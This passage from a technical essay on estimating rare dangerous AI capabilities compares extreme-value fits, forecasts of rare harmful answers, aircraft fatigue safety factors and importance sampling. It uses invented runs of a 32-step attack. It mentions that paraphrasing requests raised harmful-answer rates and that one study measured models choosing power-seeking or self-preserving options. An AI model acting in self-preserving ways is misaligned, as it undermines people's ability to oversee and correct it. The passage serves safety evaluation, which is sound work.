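A low cut-off includes ordinary runs that may have little to do with the best ones, while a high cut-off leaves almost no runs to fit. The choice makes only a modest difference in this example, where a cut-off of 9 gives 1.9% and a cut-off of 16 gives 0.8%.

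The number of exceedances is a much bigger problem. For an exponential tail, the exact 95% interval for the mean excess is twice the total excess, here 60, divided by the upper and lower 2.5% points of a chi-squared distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. Those points are 20.5 and 3.25, so the mean excess could be anywhere from 2.9 to 18.5 steps, and the chance of completing the attack anywhere from 0.05% to 9.4%. An attacker would need well over a thousand attempts for an even chance of success at the low end, and seven or eight at the high end.

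A cautious tester would look mainly at the upper confidence limit, where the graded scores help less than one might expect from the 1.2% estimate. The one-sided 95% limit is 7.7% using the mean excess and 13.9% using only the twenty failures. The 7.7% limit holds only if the tail is exponential. It also treats the 25% share of exceedances as known, although 5 exceedances in 20 runs are compatible with a true share of 9% to 49%.

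Other tail indices would give different results. The mean of a generalized Pareto distribution is σ/(1 − ξ), so for each ξ the tester can choose σ to keep the mean excess at 6 steps. The table shows the results for the same five exceedances.

| Tail index ξ | Highest possible score | Chance of completing 32 steps | Score that one run in 1,000 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 32 | 0 | 31 |
| −0.25 | 44 | 0.6% | 36 |
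| 0 | none | 1.2% | 47 |
| 0.25 | none | 1.6% | 68 |

A tester interested only in step 32 can accept not knowing whether ξ is 0 or 0.25. But five exceedances are too few to rule out a ξ of −0.5, which would put the ceiling exactly at the last step and reduce the estimated danger to zero.

### A score of 47 on a 32-step test

The last column of the table gives the equivalent of a return level. For the exponential tail, it is 14 + 6 × ln(250), or about 47 steps, which is more than the 32 steps in the test.

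A fairly harmless reading is that steps completed measure some underlying progress that could have continued past the end of the test, so 47 describes a run that finishes with plenty to spare. That would agree with the 1.2% estimate, under which about twelve runs in a thousand finish. But this reading requires progress to continue smoothly through the final steps, tailing off at the same rate as it did between steps 14 and 26. The steps of a real attack are not equal units. The 1.2% estimate is too high if the last few steps are much harder than the middle ones, and too low if they are easy for anyone who has already taken over a key account. The five exceedances can't distinguish these cases, because no run got past step 26.

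The figure of 47 is therefore a warning that the curve does not suit the scale, since an exponential tail has no upper limit and the step count stops at 32. Strictly, neither theorem applies to a score that can reach its maximum with positive probability, because the best of a large enough batch of runs is then 32 and there is no tail left to approximate. The problem becomes visible once a model starts completing all the steps. Three of Claude Mythos Preview's ten runs in April ended at exactly 32 steps, and a smooth curve cannot represent a cluster of runs at a single value.

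Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, found that a bounded scale can distort a fit in both directions. Zhou scored the outputs of four language models on 30,000 prompts each, using a classifier that returns a probability of toxicity between 0 and 1. Fits to the top 5% of scores gave tail indices from 0.91 to 1.21, which imply very heavy tails. Scores capped at 1 cannot have such tails. For one model, a fit to the top 1% gave −1.01, because many scores had piled up just below the ceiling. Zhou then converted each score v to log-odds, ln(v/(1 − v)), which have no ceiling, and refitted the top 1%. All four tail indices then lay between −0.18 and 0, close to the 0 of an exponential tail, and the fits passed a goodness-of-fit test that most of the earlier ones had failed.

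The same conversion would not work for the twenty runs because, unlike a probability that approaches 1 without reaching it, a run can complete all 32 steps. A completed run lies at infinity on the log-odds scale, so any fitted curve would give completion a probability of zero. Extreme-value methods need a measure that keeps rising as the system gets closer to the dangerous result and that can go above the highest value observed.

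### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, found such a measure for harmful answers to queries. An evaluation contains hundreds or thousands of queries, but a deployed model may receive billions, and one harmful answer may be enough to cause serious damage. The researchers therefore wanted to forecast from a small set of queries how dangerous the worst query in a much larger set would be.

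The tester first draws m queries from the same source as future deployment queries and measures each one's elicitation probability p, the chance that a single sampled output shows the harmful behaviour. Recording only whether the model refused would hide the difference between a query with a p of one in a million and one with a p of one in a thousand, because the model would almost always refuse both.

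Next, the tester converts each probability to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, one in a hundred has −1.5, and one half has 0.37. The score rises without limit as p approaches 1, so results cannot cluster at a maximum score.

The tester then takes the ten highest scores and estimates how rare each one is. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, restate this step with the usual convention, in which the share of queries at or above the i-th highest score is i/(m + 1). That matches the plot that Jones and colleagues published. An ordinary least-squares fit gives a straight line through the ten points:

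ln(share) = a × score + b

where a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. This is the same exponential tail as in the calculation for the twenty runs, now applied to queries on a different scale.

Finally, the tester extends the line. The score Q that one query in n exceeds has a share of 1/n. Solving the line for it gives

Q = −(ln n + b)/a

and exp(−exp(−Q)) converts Q back to a probability. (The formula as Jones and colleagues print it has the wrong sign on b. Schwarzer and Niekum give the form used here.)

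As an invented example, suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, the line gives an elicitation probability p of one in a million for the top 1% of queries and one in ten thousand for the top 0.1%. This tenfold increase in rarity raises the score by 0.405, which is the same as multiplying −ln p by two thirds, and each further tenfold increase does the same. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a p of about 0.2%, the worst of 100,000 about 1.7% and the worst of a million about 6.5%. The forecast for a million queries therefore includes one that succeeds about once in fifteen tries, even though no query in the evaluation came close to producing harm.

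The argument for the straight line comes partly from the theorems and partly from an analogy. The theorems allow three kinds of tail, and Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel kind, with a tail index of zero. They point out that a language model's average loss, the average of −ln p over the text it predicts, falls as a power of the amount of training. Searching through more queries for the one with the highest p is also a form of optimisation, so −ln p for the best query might fall as a power of the number of queries. The score would then rise linearly with ln n, as the method requires. This analogy makes the Gumbel choice plausible but doesn't prove it, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

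### How well the forecasts did

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and removed those that already contained the key part of the answer. They then measured elicitation probabilities for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. To save compute, they mostly calculated the probability that a model would give one particular answer, which takes a single pass through the model instead of repeated sampling.

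The evaluation sets held 100 to 1,000 queries, and the simulated deployments held 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, the researchers fitted a log-normal model, which amounts to fitting a normal curve to all the scores, so typical queries determine its tail. The table shows how well each method predicted the highest elicitation probability in the deployment set.

| | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
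|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The forecasts from the ten highest scores came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that share and the average error describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of a thousand on average. A typical forecast was therefore quite good, but the large misses matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

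More data helped the line much more than the log-normal fit. Going from 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries cut the line's average error from about 2.0 powers of ten to 1.3, but cut the log-normal error by only 0.08. One would expect this if typical queries provide little information about the worst ones. A larger evaluation set moves the ten highest scores further into the tail, while a curve fitted to all the scores still gets most of its shape from the middle.

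The method's lower rate of underestimates is an advantage in safety testing, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. But that lower rate is partly due to bias, since an unbiased method would underestimate about half the time. Schwarzer and Niekum trace some of this bias to the rule that assigns a rarity to each score. On average, the rule treats the highest scores as less rare than they are, so the fitted line rises too steeply with rarity and the forecast tends to be too high. Jones and colleagues also noticed that the overestimate grew as they forecast further ahead.

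Extending the line answers two other questions besides the worst single query. One is how many queries have an elicitation probability above some level, such as 50%. When no query in the evaluation set had crossed the level, or too few had to measure the frequency directly, the forecasts of that frequency were off by about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the log-normal fit. The other question is the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output when each of n queries gets a single answer:

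1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the formula for repeated attempts, with a different p for each attempt. With 1,000 evaluation queries and deployments of up to 500,000, the line was off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten and the log-normal fit by 2.5. Jones and colleagues found that the aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high p, because many small probabilities add up.

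Because a model can convey the same information in many different words, the researchers also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku that counted any answer containing a key term. They estimated each p by sampling 100 to 500 outputs per query. The forecast's average error for the worst query was 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 from using the highest p in the evaluation set as the forecast. These probabilities were much larger than those of specific answers, which left less room for error. When the highest p rose from below one half in the evaluation to above one half in deployment, the forecast predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

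They also tested the method on behaviour other than misuse. The queries were 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant, and the behaviour was choosing a power-seeking or self-preserving option in a multiple-choice question. On single questions, the line's average error was 0.06 powers of ten, half the log-normal fit's 0.12. When the researchers combined answers over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. They caution that answers to synthetic multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in more open situations.

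All of these tests favoured the method because the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source. A determined attacker adapts to whatever the model refuses, and Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts for real user prompts could be far too low. The longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to billions of queries, but they could not check this without measuring the results of that many queries.

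A more basic difficulty for evaluators of long attacks is that the method starts from elicitation probabilities, which are expensive to measure for an agent. The twenty invented runs all use one prompt, so they provide only one elicitation probability, estimated at zero. To draw the line, a tester would need many different prompts or set-ups and a usable p for at least the best ten. Software can directly compute the probability of given words in a short answer, but there is no such calculation for completing a 32-step attack by any of its possible routes. At $168 a run, as on Zero Energy, 500 runs on each of 100 prompts would cost $8.4 million. Even then, most prompts with a p far below one in 500 would show no successes.

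## Safety factors from metal fatigue testing

Aircraft engineers often have even fewer results to work with. A fatigue test of a complete wing costs so much that a manufacturer may run only one or two, too few to estimate how early the weakest wings will fail. Engineers therefore rely on decades of tests on similar structures to estimate how much the lives of nominally identical parts vary. They use the new test only to establish the typical life of the new design. They then divide that life by a safety factor large enough to allow for weak parts that nobody tested. On this view, twenty runs are too few to estimate both the typical score and the spread, and an evaluator should estimate the spread mostly from other systems.

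Engineers divide the typical fatigue life by a safety factor to get a figure that almost every part will exceed. In a capability test the danger is a high score rather than a short life, so an evaluator would multiply the typical score by a factor to get a figure that almost no run will exceed.

### From repeated loads to a safe life

Fatigue is the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads, each of which the metal could easily bear once. The final break can come without warning, as it did in the Comet airliner accidents of 1954. To measure fatigue, a laboratory loads a small specimen over and over at a fixed stress and counts the cycles until it cracks or breaks. Repeating this at several stresses gives a stress-life curve, which shows how many cycles the metal typically survives at each one. Wirsching (1983), in *Statistical Summaries of Fatigue Data for Design Purposes*, gives the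 usual formula:

N × S^m = A

where N is the number of cycles to failure, S is the stress, and m and A are constants for the material. The exponent m is large enough to make life very sensitive to stress. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, and the FAA's *AC 23-13A* (2005), its guidance on fatigue in small aeroplanes, warns that 1% more stress can shorten the expected life by more than 5%. That corresponds to an m of about 5.

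Lives also vary a great deal at the same stress. Plaskitt, Wynn-Jones and Halfpenny, in *Weibull or Lognormal Distribution to Characterize Fatigue Life Scatter*, reanalysed a 1955 experiment on 18 sheets of one aluminium alloy, all under the same load. The weakest sheet broke after 636,000 cycles and the strongest after 2,368,000. Plaskitt and colleagues explain that cracks start in the microstructure of the metal, and no two specimens are the same at that scale. According to Wirsching, the standard deviation of life is commonly 20% to 40% of the mean at high stresses, where lives are short, and can exceed 100% at low stresses. The standard deviation of a metal's strength under a single load is usually below 10% of the mean.

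Small specimens lack the joints, fittings and rivet holes where cracks start in a real aircraft, so manufacturers also run full-scale tests on a whole airframe or a major part such as a wing. Machinery applies the loads of many flights, including gusts, manoeuvres, landings and cabin pressure, while inspectors look for cracks. On a typical small aeroplane, the large change in load between resting on the ground and flying, which occurs once per flight, may do two-thirds to three-quarters of the damage to the wing.

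The safe life is the number of flights or flight hours after which the operator must retire or replace the structure. The FAA treats the first detectable crack as the end of life, because a safe-life evaluation usually includes no measurement of how fast the crack would grow or how much strength would remain. The calculation is

safe life = mean test life ÷ scatter factor

Fatigue engineers call the safety factor on life the "scatter factor", and they divide the mean test life by it to get the safe life. They use the logarithmic mean because fatigue lives vary by ratios more than by fixed amounts. If the two wings of a test aircraft crack after 100,000 and 200,000 hours, their logarithmic mean is about 141,000 hours, compared with an ordinary average of 150,000. The FAA requires a factor of 4.00 for two aluminium specimens, so the safe life would be about 35,000 hours.

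### Deriving the factor

Suppose that the logarithms of the lives follow a normal distribution, which makes the lives themselves log-normal. Let μ be the mean of the base-10 logarithms and s their standard deviation, which the engineer knows from earlier tests on similar structures. A share R of all parts, the reliability, will last longer than the life whose logarithm is

μ − z_R × s

where z_R is the normal quantile for R. For 99.9% reliability, z_R is 3.09.

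The engineer does not know μ, only the mean M of n test results. That mean has a standard deviation of s/√n, so with confidence C the true μ is at least

M − z_C × s/√n

where z_C is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Combining the two steps gives a safe life whose logarithm is M − s × (z_R + z_C/√n). The factor F by which the engineer divides the mean test life is therefore

log10 F = s × (z_R + z_C/√n)

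If s = 0.14, the factor at 99.9% reliability and 95% confidence is 4.6 for one test and 3.5 for four. Even an unlimited number of tests would lower it only to 2.7, because more tests locate the average part more precisely but don't make the weak parts any stronger. The scatter matters much more than the number of tests. Raising s to 0.20 nearly doubles the factor for a single test, to 8.9.

These illustrative values of s turn out to be the ones the FAA uses for aluminium and titanium. Its formula for the factor is slightly different:

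log10 F = 3.511 × s × √(1 + 1/n)

It comes from comparing a new part directly with the test mean. The two differ because of the new part's own scatter, with variance s², and the error in the mean, with variance s²/n. The 3.511 gives a part a 99.9777% probability of reaching its safe life without a detectable crack, so about one part in 4,500 would crack early. The table gives the FAA's values of s, the factors it prints for aluminium, and the factors its formula gives for the other metals.

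| Material of the structure | s | Factor, one test | Factor, four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium alloys | 0.14 | 4.96 | 3.54 |
| Steels, 100,000 to 200,000 psi | 0.17 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| Titanium alloys | 0.20 | 9.8 | 6.1 |
| Steels, 200,000 to 300,000 psi | 0.25 | 17.4 | 9.6 |

The FAA's 4.96 and the 4.6 above are based on the same scatter and differ only in strictness. A factor of 4.96 gives 99.9% reliability with about 97% confidence if the engineer counts only overestimates of the life, as in the first formula. The FAA states 93.95% confidence, which matches a calculation that counts errors in both directions. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Determining Safe-Life, Inspection Threshold and Recurring Inspection Intervals*, an industry standard for aeroplanes, lists the FAA's guidance among its references.

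### Where the scatter figure comes from

When Albrecht published *Statistical Evaluation of a Limited Number of Fatigue Test Specimens* (1963), engineers set the fatigue limits of many full-scale components from fewer than five tests. Albrecht, who worked at Boeing, argued that ordinary statistics on so few specimens would give "extremely low and unrealistic allowable stresses". Albrecht proposed taking the scatter from components and materials with many test results, and using the few new tests only to estimate the average. The paper includes a table of the resulting safety factors.

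Impellizzeri (1966), in *Development of a Scatter Factor Applicable to Aircraft Fatigue Life*, applied the idea to whole aircraft. A review of numerous test results indicated that lives are log-normal and that s is constant within a certain range of average lives. An engineer needs that constancy to apply a value of s from one structure to another. Impellizzeri estimated s from tests of 120 composite aluminium structures, which are assembled from several parts. The paper also covered tests that show only the shorter of two lives, such as a test that ends when either wing cracks.

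Young and Ekvall (1981) added to the evidence in *Reliability of Fatigue Testing*. They analysed laboratory results for 2,417 specimens in 553 groups tested at constant load, and about 5,000 specimens in 1,288 groups tested under spectrum loading, a varied sequence of loads meant to resemble service. The constant-load groups were all aluminium, while the spectrum-loading groups also included titanium, steel and nickel.

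The average group had only about four specimens, far too few to estimate s well. If the true s is 0.14, the standard deviation of four specimens will fall between 0.04 and 0.25 in 95% of such groups. An engineer who put a group's own figure into the formula for four tests could get a factor anywhere from 1.4 to 9.3. Pooling the groups solves this if they share the same s. The analyst takes each specimen's deviation from the mean of its own group, adds up the squares, divides by the number of specimens minus the number of groups, and takes the square root. The 2,417 constant-load specimens would then give s to within about 3%.

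Young and Ekvall's results give some reason to doubt that one s is enough. They studied how the standard deviation varied from group to group, and no distribution they tried was the best fit for every set of groups. Other pooled figures for aluminium also differ from the FAA's. Wirsching reports that Whittaker, in a large study, recommended a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 22% for aluminium alloys. For a log-normal distribution, that is an s of about 0.09, which would lower the factor for a single test from 4.6 to 2.8.

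Pooling can also make s too large. In an exercise that Wirsching summarises, 18 laboratories tested the same steel. For one measure of life, the median laboratory's coefficient of variation was about 20%, while the screened data from all 18 together gave 46%. Wirsching considers the combined figure unreasonably high for design, because it mixes the scatter of the steel with differences between laboratories. Measuring each specimen's deviation from its own group's mean avoids this.

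### When the scatter must come from the sample

An engineer with no relevant experience to borrow must estimate s from the same few specimens as the mean. The formula above then gives too small a factor, because a handful of specimens may happen to have similar lives. The correct method uses a tolerance factor k:

limit = sample mean − k × sample standard deviation

Statisticians choose k so that, in 95% of repeated samples, at least 99% of all parts lie above the limit. (For scores, the minus sign in the engineer's formula becomes a plus.) The limit is a tolerance bound, like the one based on the best of a set of runs, but it assumes a normal distribution and so can extend beyond the data. The next table gives k for several sample sizes. It also shows the effect of not knowing s beforehand, by comparing the life factor when the sample gives s = 0.14 with the life factor when the engineer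 already knew that s was 0.14.

| Specimens | k, with s estimated | Life factor, s estimated | Life factor, s known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.6 | 30 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

Using scatter measured in other tests reduces the safety factor from 30 to 2.9 for three specimens, but only from 2.9 to 2.4 for twenty. A single specimen gives no standard deviation, so a limit can't be calculated without scatter from other tests.

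Wirsching analyzed seven stainless-steel specimens with an s of 0.143 about the fitted curve. The tolerance factor for seven specimens is 4.64, which places the design curve at a life about 4.6 times shorter than the typical one. If s had been known, 2.6 times would have been enough. Wirsching found that such curves seem unreasonably conservative with seven or fewer specimens, because they mostly reflect uncertainty about the estimates. He offered an alternative that aims for 1% of failures below the curve without a separate 95% confidence requirement, which gives a factor of 3.6 here. But the large tolerance factors are justified when the test results are the only evidence, because three specimens are compatible with a much larger s than the one they show. An engineer who finds a factor of 30 absurd is relying, perhaps reasonably, on knowledge of other metals.

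For the twenty invented runs, the natural logarithms of the step counts have a mean of 2.257 and a standard deviation of 0.584. Multiplying the standard deviation by the tolerance factor of 3.3 and adding the mean gives 4.18, the logarithm of about 65. If scores are log-normal, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs would stay below 65 steps, which does not rule out completion at step 32.

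Borrowing a standard deviation from other systems would help only a little. If those systems had shown that the true value was 0.584, the limit would fall to 46 steps. It would fall below 32 only if the borrowed value were under 0.45. The runs' sample standard deviation is 0.25 in base-10 logarithms, which is as much scatter as the FAA assumes for the strongest steels.

The same log-normal curve puts the chance of completing the attack at about 1.9%, with a 95% upper limit of roughly 8%. The exponential tail gave 1.2% and 7.7%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but neither curve is based on any data beyond step 26. The upper limit of 65 steps, like the earlier figure of 47, also exceeds the 32 steps in the test.

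### Factors without a failure probability

Before engineers attached probabilities to scatter factors, they often chose the factors by custom. Alfred Freudenthal, a founder of structural reliability theory, criticized this practice in a report for the US Air Force, *Reliability Assessment of Aircraft Structures Based on Probabilistic Interpretation of the Scatter* (1975). He described certifying a safe life this way as no more than a numbers game. He objected that arbitrary factors of 2 to 4 leave the probability of an early failure "completely undefined". The tested life was also doubtful, because development tests seldom used loads that fully represented service.

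The proposed replacement started from the first failure in a fleet. An average life has little practical use for an operator, because about half the aircraft would already have failed by then. Freudenthal therefore defined the scatter factor as the ratio between the typical life estimated from tests and the life of the first aircraft to fail. For a single test and a fleet of m aircraft, the factor is

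F = [m × R/(1 − R)]^(1/α)

where R is now the probability that no aircraft in the fleet fails before its safe life. The lives follow a Weibull distribution, a standard model for the weakest member of a group, and α is its shape parameter. A larger α means less scatter, and Freudenthal's preliminary value for aluminium was 4. At 90% fleet reliability, this gives a factor of 2.3 for three aircraft, 3.9 for 25, 6.9 for 250 and 9.7 for 1,000. A factor of 4 applied to a fleet of 250 leaves an even chance that at least one aircraft fails early.

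An attacker who makes more attempts is more likely to get an extreme result, just as a larger fleet is more likely to have an early fatigue failure. If 99% of runs stay within a limit, about ten in a thousand attempts would be expected to exceed it.

The FAA's guidance addresses part of the objection. It keeps the factor of 4.0 for two aluminium specimens but derives it from a stated s and a stated probability. However, that probability applies to one structural component. Freudenthal had already criticised work by Impellizzeri and colleagues for calculating the factor for a single aircraft instead of a fleet. If 250 aircraft each have one such component, and each component has a 99.9777% chance of not cracking early, the chance that at least one cracks early is at most 5.6%. Freudenthal's formula gives 29% for the same factor of 4.96 from a single test.

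The two models disagree although they assume nearly the same scatter. A Weibull distribution with α = 4 has a standard deviation of 0.14 in log10 life, the same as the FAA's value for aluminium. But the Weibull gives more weight to very short lives, while the log-normal is symmetric on the log scale. The shape of the distribution also affects how much a second test helps. In the FAA's formula, a second test lowers the factor from 4.96 to 4.00, because the first specimen might have been unusually strong. In Freudenthal's model, unusually strong specimens are rare, so a second test changes the factor by only about 1% at 90% fleet reliability, and Freudenthal thought its cost could hardly be justified.

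Plaskitt and colleagues show how hard it is to choose between the log-normal and Weibull distributions from a normal amount of data. For the 18 aluminium sheets, the life that all but one specimen in 10,000 should exceed is about 303,000 cycles with a log-normal fit and 86,000 with a Weibull fit. These are shorter than the typical life of 1.29 million cycles by factors of about 4 and 15. An earlier study by Brot had favoured the Weibull, using 86 results from a mixture of aluminium alloys and specimen types. Plaskitt and colleagues assembled a much larger and more uniform set of 371 tests on one landing-gear steel, all from the same laboratory and at practically the same stress. Both models fitted well between 10% and 90% of failures, but the log-normal was clearly better among the shortest lives. This supports the FAA's choice of the log-normal, though the tests used a different metal and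 small specimens.

Freudenthal thought it "quite doubtful" that designers could aim for a fleet reliability above about 90%, because the estimates of α varied so much. The required factors would be much smaller if there were a minimum life below which no part can fail. For a fleet of 250 with α = 3 and a target of 99%, a minimum of one-tenth of the typical life would cut the factor to about a quarter of its value. But it is hard to tell from a small sample whether such a minimum exists, just as five exceedances could not show whether the twenty runs have a ceiling at step 32.

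### Splitting a factor by cause

The largest well-known life factor comes from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) code for boilers and pressure vessels. As Wirsching describes the 1969 version, the code starts with a curve through the middle of the data from small specimens, then draws one curve at half the strain and another at one-twentieth of the life. Designers use whichever is more cautious at each point. By the stress-life formula, halving the stress multiplies life by 2^m. The factor of 20 on life is therefore more cautious where m is 3, since 2^3 is 8, and the factor of 2 on stress is more cautious where m is 5, since 2^5 is 32.

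The factor of 20 is about four times the FAA's 4.96, but it covers more than scatter. The usual account is that it is the product of 2 for scatter in the data, 2.5 for the larger size of real components, and 4 for surface finish, atmosphere and similar differences. Most of it therefore converts the life of a small, polished specimen in laboratory air into that of a real vessel. Engineers who treated the full 20 as a safety margin would overestimate their margin, because ordinary service conditions use up much of it.

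Splitting the factor also lets engineers correct one cause without changing the rest. Later tests showed that, under some conditions, carbon steel lasts only one-seventieth as long in reactor water as in air. An allowance for atmosphere within a factor of 4 is too small to cover that reduction. Researchers working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed a separate correction factor for the effect of water, which vessels that hold no reactor water do not need. The NRC's *Effect of LWR Water Environments on the Fatigue Life of Reactor Materials* (2018) updated the correction using a much larger set of laboratory data.

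The FAA also treats different sources of uncertainty separately. If a manufacturer tests a component instead of a full structure, the scatter factor rises by half, from 3.70 to 5.55 for three aluminium specimens, because the test leaves out neighbouring parts that might add stress. If the manufacturer relies on calculation with the FAA's own stress-life data, the factor is 8.0. The FAA accounts for differences in how owners fly their aircraft outside the scatter factor, by assuming a load frequency 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

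### What AI tests would need

An evaluator could use the life-factor formula today, but would need a value for s. Estimating s would take repeated runs by many comparable systems on comparable tasks, with the same limits on tools and tokens. Evaluators would have to publish every run, because the spread can't be calculated from an average. If the systems all have the same s, ten runs from each of a hundred systems would be enough to estimate it to within about 5%.

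AI models may not have a stable value of s, the measure of scatter, because developers replace them within months. In contrast, fatigue results for an aluminium alloy made next year will scatter much like those for the same alloy today. On Zero Energy, no value of s taken from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have covered the gap to GPT-6 Astra, because that gap is a change in the typical result, which a scatter factor does not address. Similarly, a fatigue factor based on one design's test life cannot certify another design.

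A step count also differs from a metal part's life because it cannot exceed 32, whereas a part's life has no fixed upper limit and engineers usually test until something cracks. A closer counterpart to life might be the amount of computation a system uses before it completes the attack. A small amount would be the dangerous result, and the twenty runs would resemble test parts that were still intact when testing stopped.

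The FAA lets a manufacturer end a test in which no crack has appeared once the structure has survived its intended service life multiplied by the scatter factor. An evaluator could similarly take the token budget an attacker is likely to have, multiply it by a factor based on pooled data, and require that the system fail even with that larger budget. With a factor of 5, a claim about attackers who can use 10 million tokens per run would require runs of 50 million. Such a test could still miss a capability that a better prompt would have revealed with a tenth of the tokens. Attackers search for whatever makes the system succeed, whereas the loads from gusts and landings are not aimed at a wing's weakest joint.

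## Making rare successes common and correcting for it

Confidence bounds, fitted tails and safety factors all leave the test unchanged. When success is rare, most runs are failures that look much alike. At p = 0.001, a thousand runs yield about one success. Advocates of a fourth approach think this wastes most of the testing budget. They change the conditions until the system succeeds often, measure its success rate, and use that to estimate the rate under the original conditions. Physicists and reliability engineers use such methods for events too rare to observe directly. The hard part is correcting for the changed conditions, because a mistake there can make a dangerous system look safe.

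### Importance sampling

Suppose that a tester has an altered copy of a system that produces harmful outputs more often than the original. Let f(x) be the probability that the original produces a particular complete output x, and g(x) the probability that the copy does. Let h(x) be 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it is not. The success probability p of the original is the sum of f(x)h(x) over all possible outputs, and multiplying and dividing each term by g(x) leaves that sum unchanged:

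p = Σ f(x) × h(x) = Σ g(x) × [f(x)/g(x)] × h(x)

The second sum is an average over outputs of the copy. The tester can therefore estimate it by sampling n outputs from the copy, weighting each harmful one by f(x)/g(x), counting each harmless one as zero, and taking the mean. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If the copy produces some harmful output 500 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as 1/500 of a success. With a language model, the tester can compute f(x) and g(x) by multiplying the probabilities that each model assigns to the output's tokens.

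The estimate is right on average, and its variance is

(1/n) × [Σ f(x)² × h(x)/g(x) − p²]

compared with p(1 − p)/n for ordinary sampling. The ideal copy would produce only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the original does. Every output would then have a weight of exactly p, and a single sample would give the answer. Building such a copy would require knowing the harmful outputs and their probabilities in advance, but a rough approximation can still save many runs.

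Suppose, for example, that a system can complete an attack through either a stolen password or an unpatched server, and that all runs that take the same route have the same weight.

| Route | Original system | Altered copy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Unpatched server | 0.0008 | 0.4 | 0.002 |

In 100 runs of the copy, about 50 succeed, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/100 = 0.001, which is the correct total. Its standard error is 0.0001, or 10% of the answer. Ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 runs to be as precise.

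Now suppose a different copy succeeds half the time through the password but never tries the server. The weight for the password route is 0.0002/0.5 = 0.0004, so the estimate is 0.0002, a fifth of the true value. The standard error is again about 10% of the estimate, so the tester could not tell from the results that the estimate is too low. More runs would reduce the standard error but would not correct the estimate.

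A copy that tries the server very rarely is almost as bad. If it succeeds by that route once in 10,000 runs, each such success has a weight of 8. About 99% of 100-run tests would contain no such success and give an estimate near 0.0002. The remaining 1% would give about 0.08, which is 80 times too high. The average over all possible tests is still correct, but a tester who runs only one test will almost certainly get a figure that is too low.

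### Harmful answers in 10,000 tries

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to harmful answers from language models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first measured how much a single answer can miss by comparing each model's most probable answer with 10,000 sampled answers. They used 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without adding tricks to get round the models' safety training.

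| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes matter more as the number of tries grows. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never produced a harmful one. The 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge makes this mistake less often than that, at least on that model's answers, but some of the increase could still come from the judge's mistakes.

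To make their estimates, Angell and colleagues sampled from a copy of each model altered to misbehave more often, and weighted the results as above. They report that this method matched the estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The reduction is far smaller than the thousandfold one in the invented example because a real copy doesn't match the original's harmful outputs as closely. Altering the model more strongly makes harmful answers more common, but it can also make them less like the ones the original would give, which raises the estimate's variance.

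The brute-force check used 10,000 samples per request, so it provides little information about probabilities well below one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues excluded from the comparison any request for which brute force found no harmful answer. Testers would need the method most for those requests, but the support for its accuracy on them is mainly theoretical.

Many of the estimates for reworded requests are in that range. The researchers had a language model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from about one in 7 million with the original wording to about one in 700 with the most harmful paraphrase. Ordinary sampling from the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner,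 which supports those estimates, but the very low estimates remain unchecked.

Even a precise estimate of p therefore applies to only one wording. Angell and colleagues addressed this by using the estimates for 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst probability among the other 70%, and found the predictions reliable. Such estimates could replace the single-answer probabilities that Jones and colleagues mostly used in their forecasts.

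The method has not yet been applied to long attacks. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that do not reason before answering, and they needed access to the models' internals. Long runs also require multiplying many weights together. Suppose the weight at each of 32 steps averages 1, with a variance of 0.25. The product also averages 1, but its variance is 1.25^32 − 1, or about 1,260. Estimating that average to within 10% would take about 126,000 runs.

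### Splitting a task into stages

A long task offers another way to make success common, because a tester can start runs partway through. If a system can finish only by passing four stages in order, then

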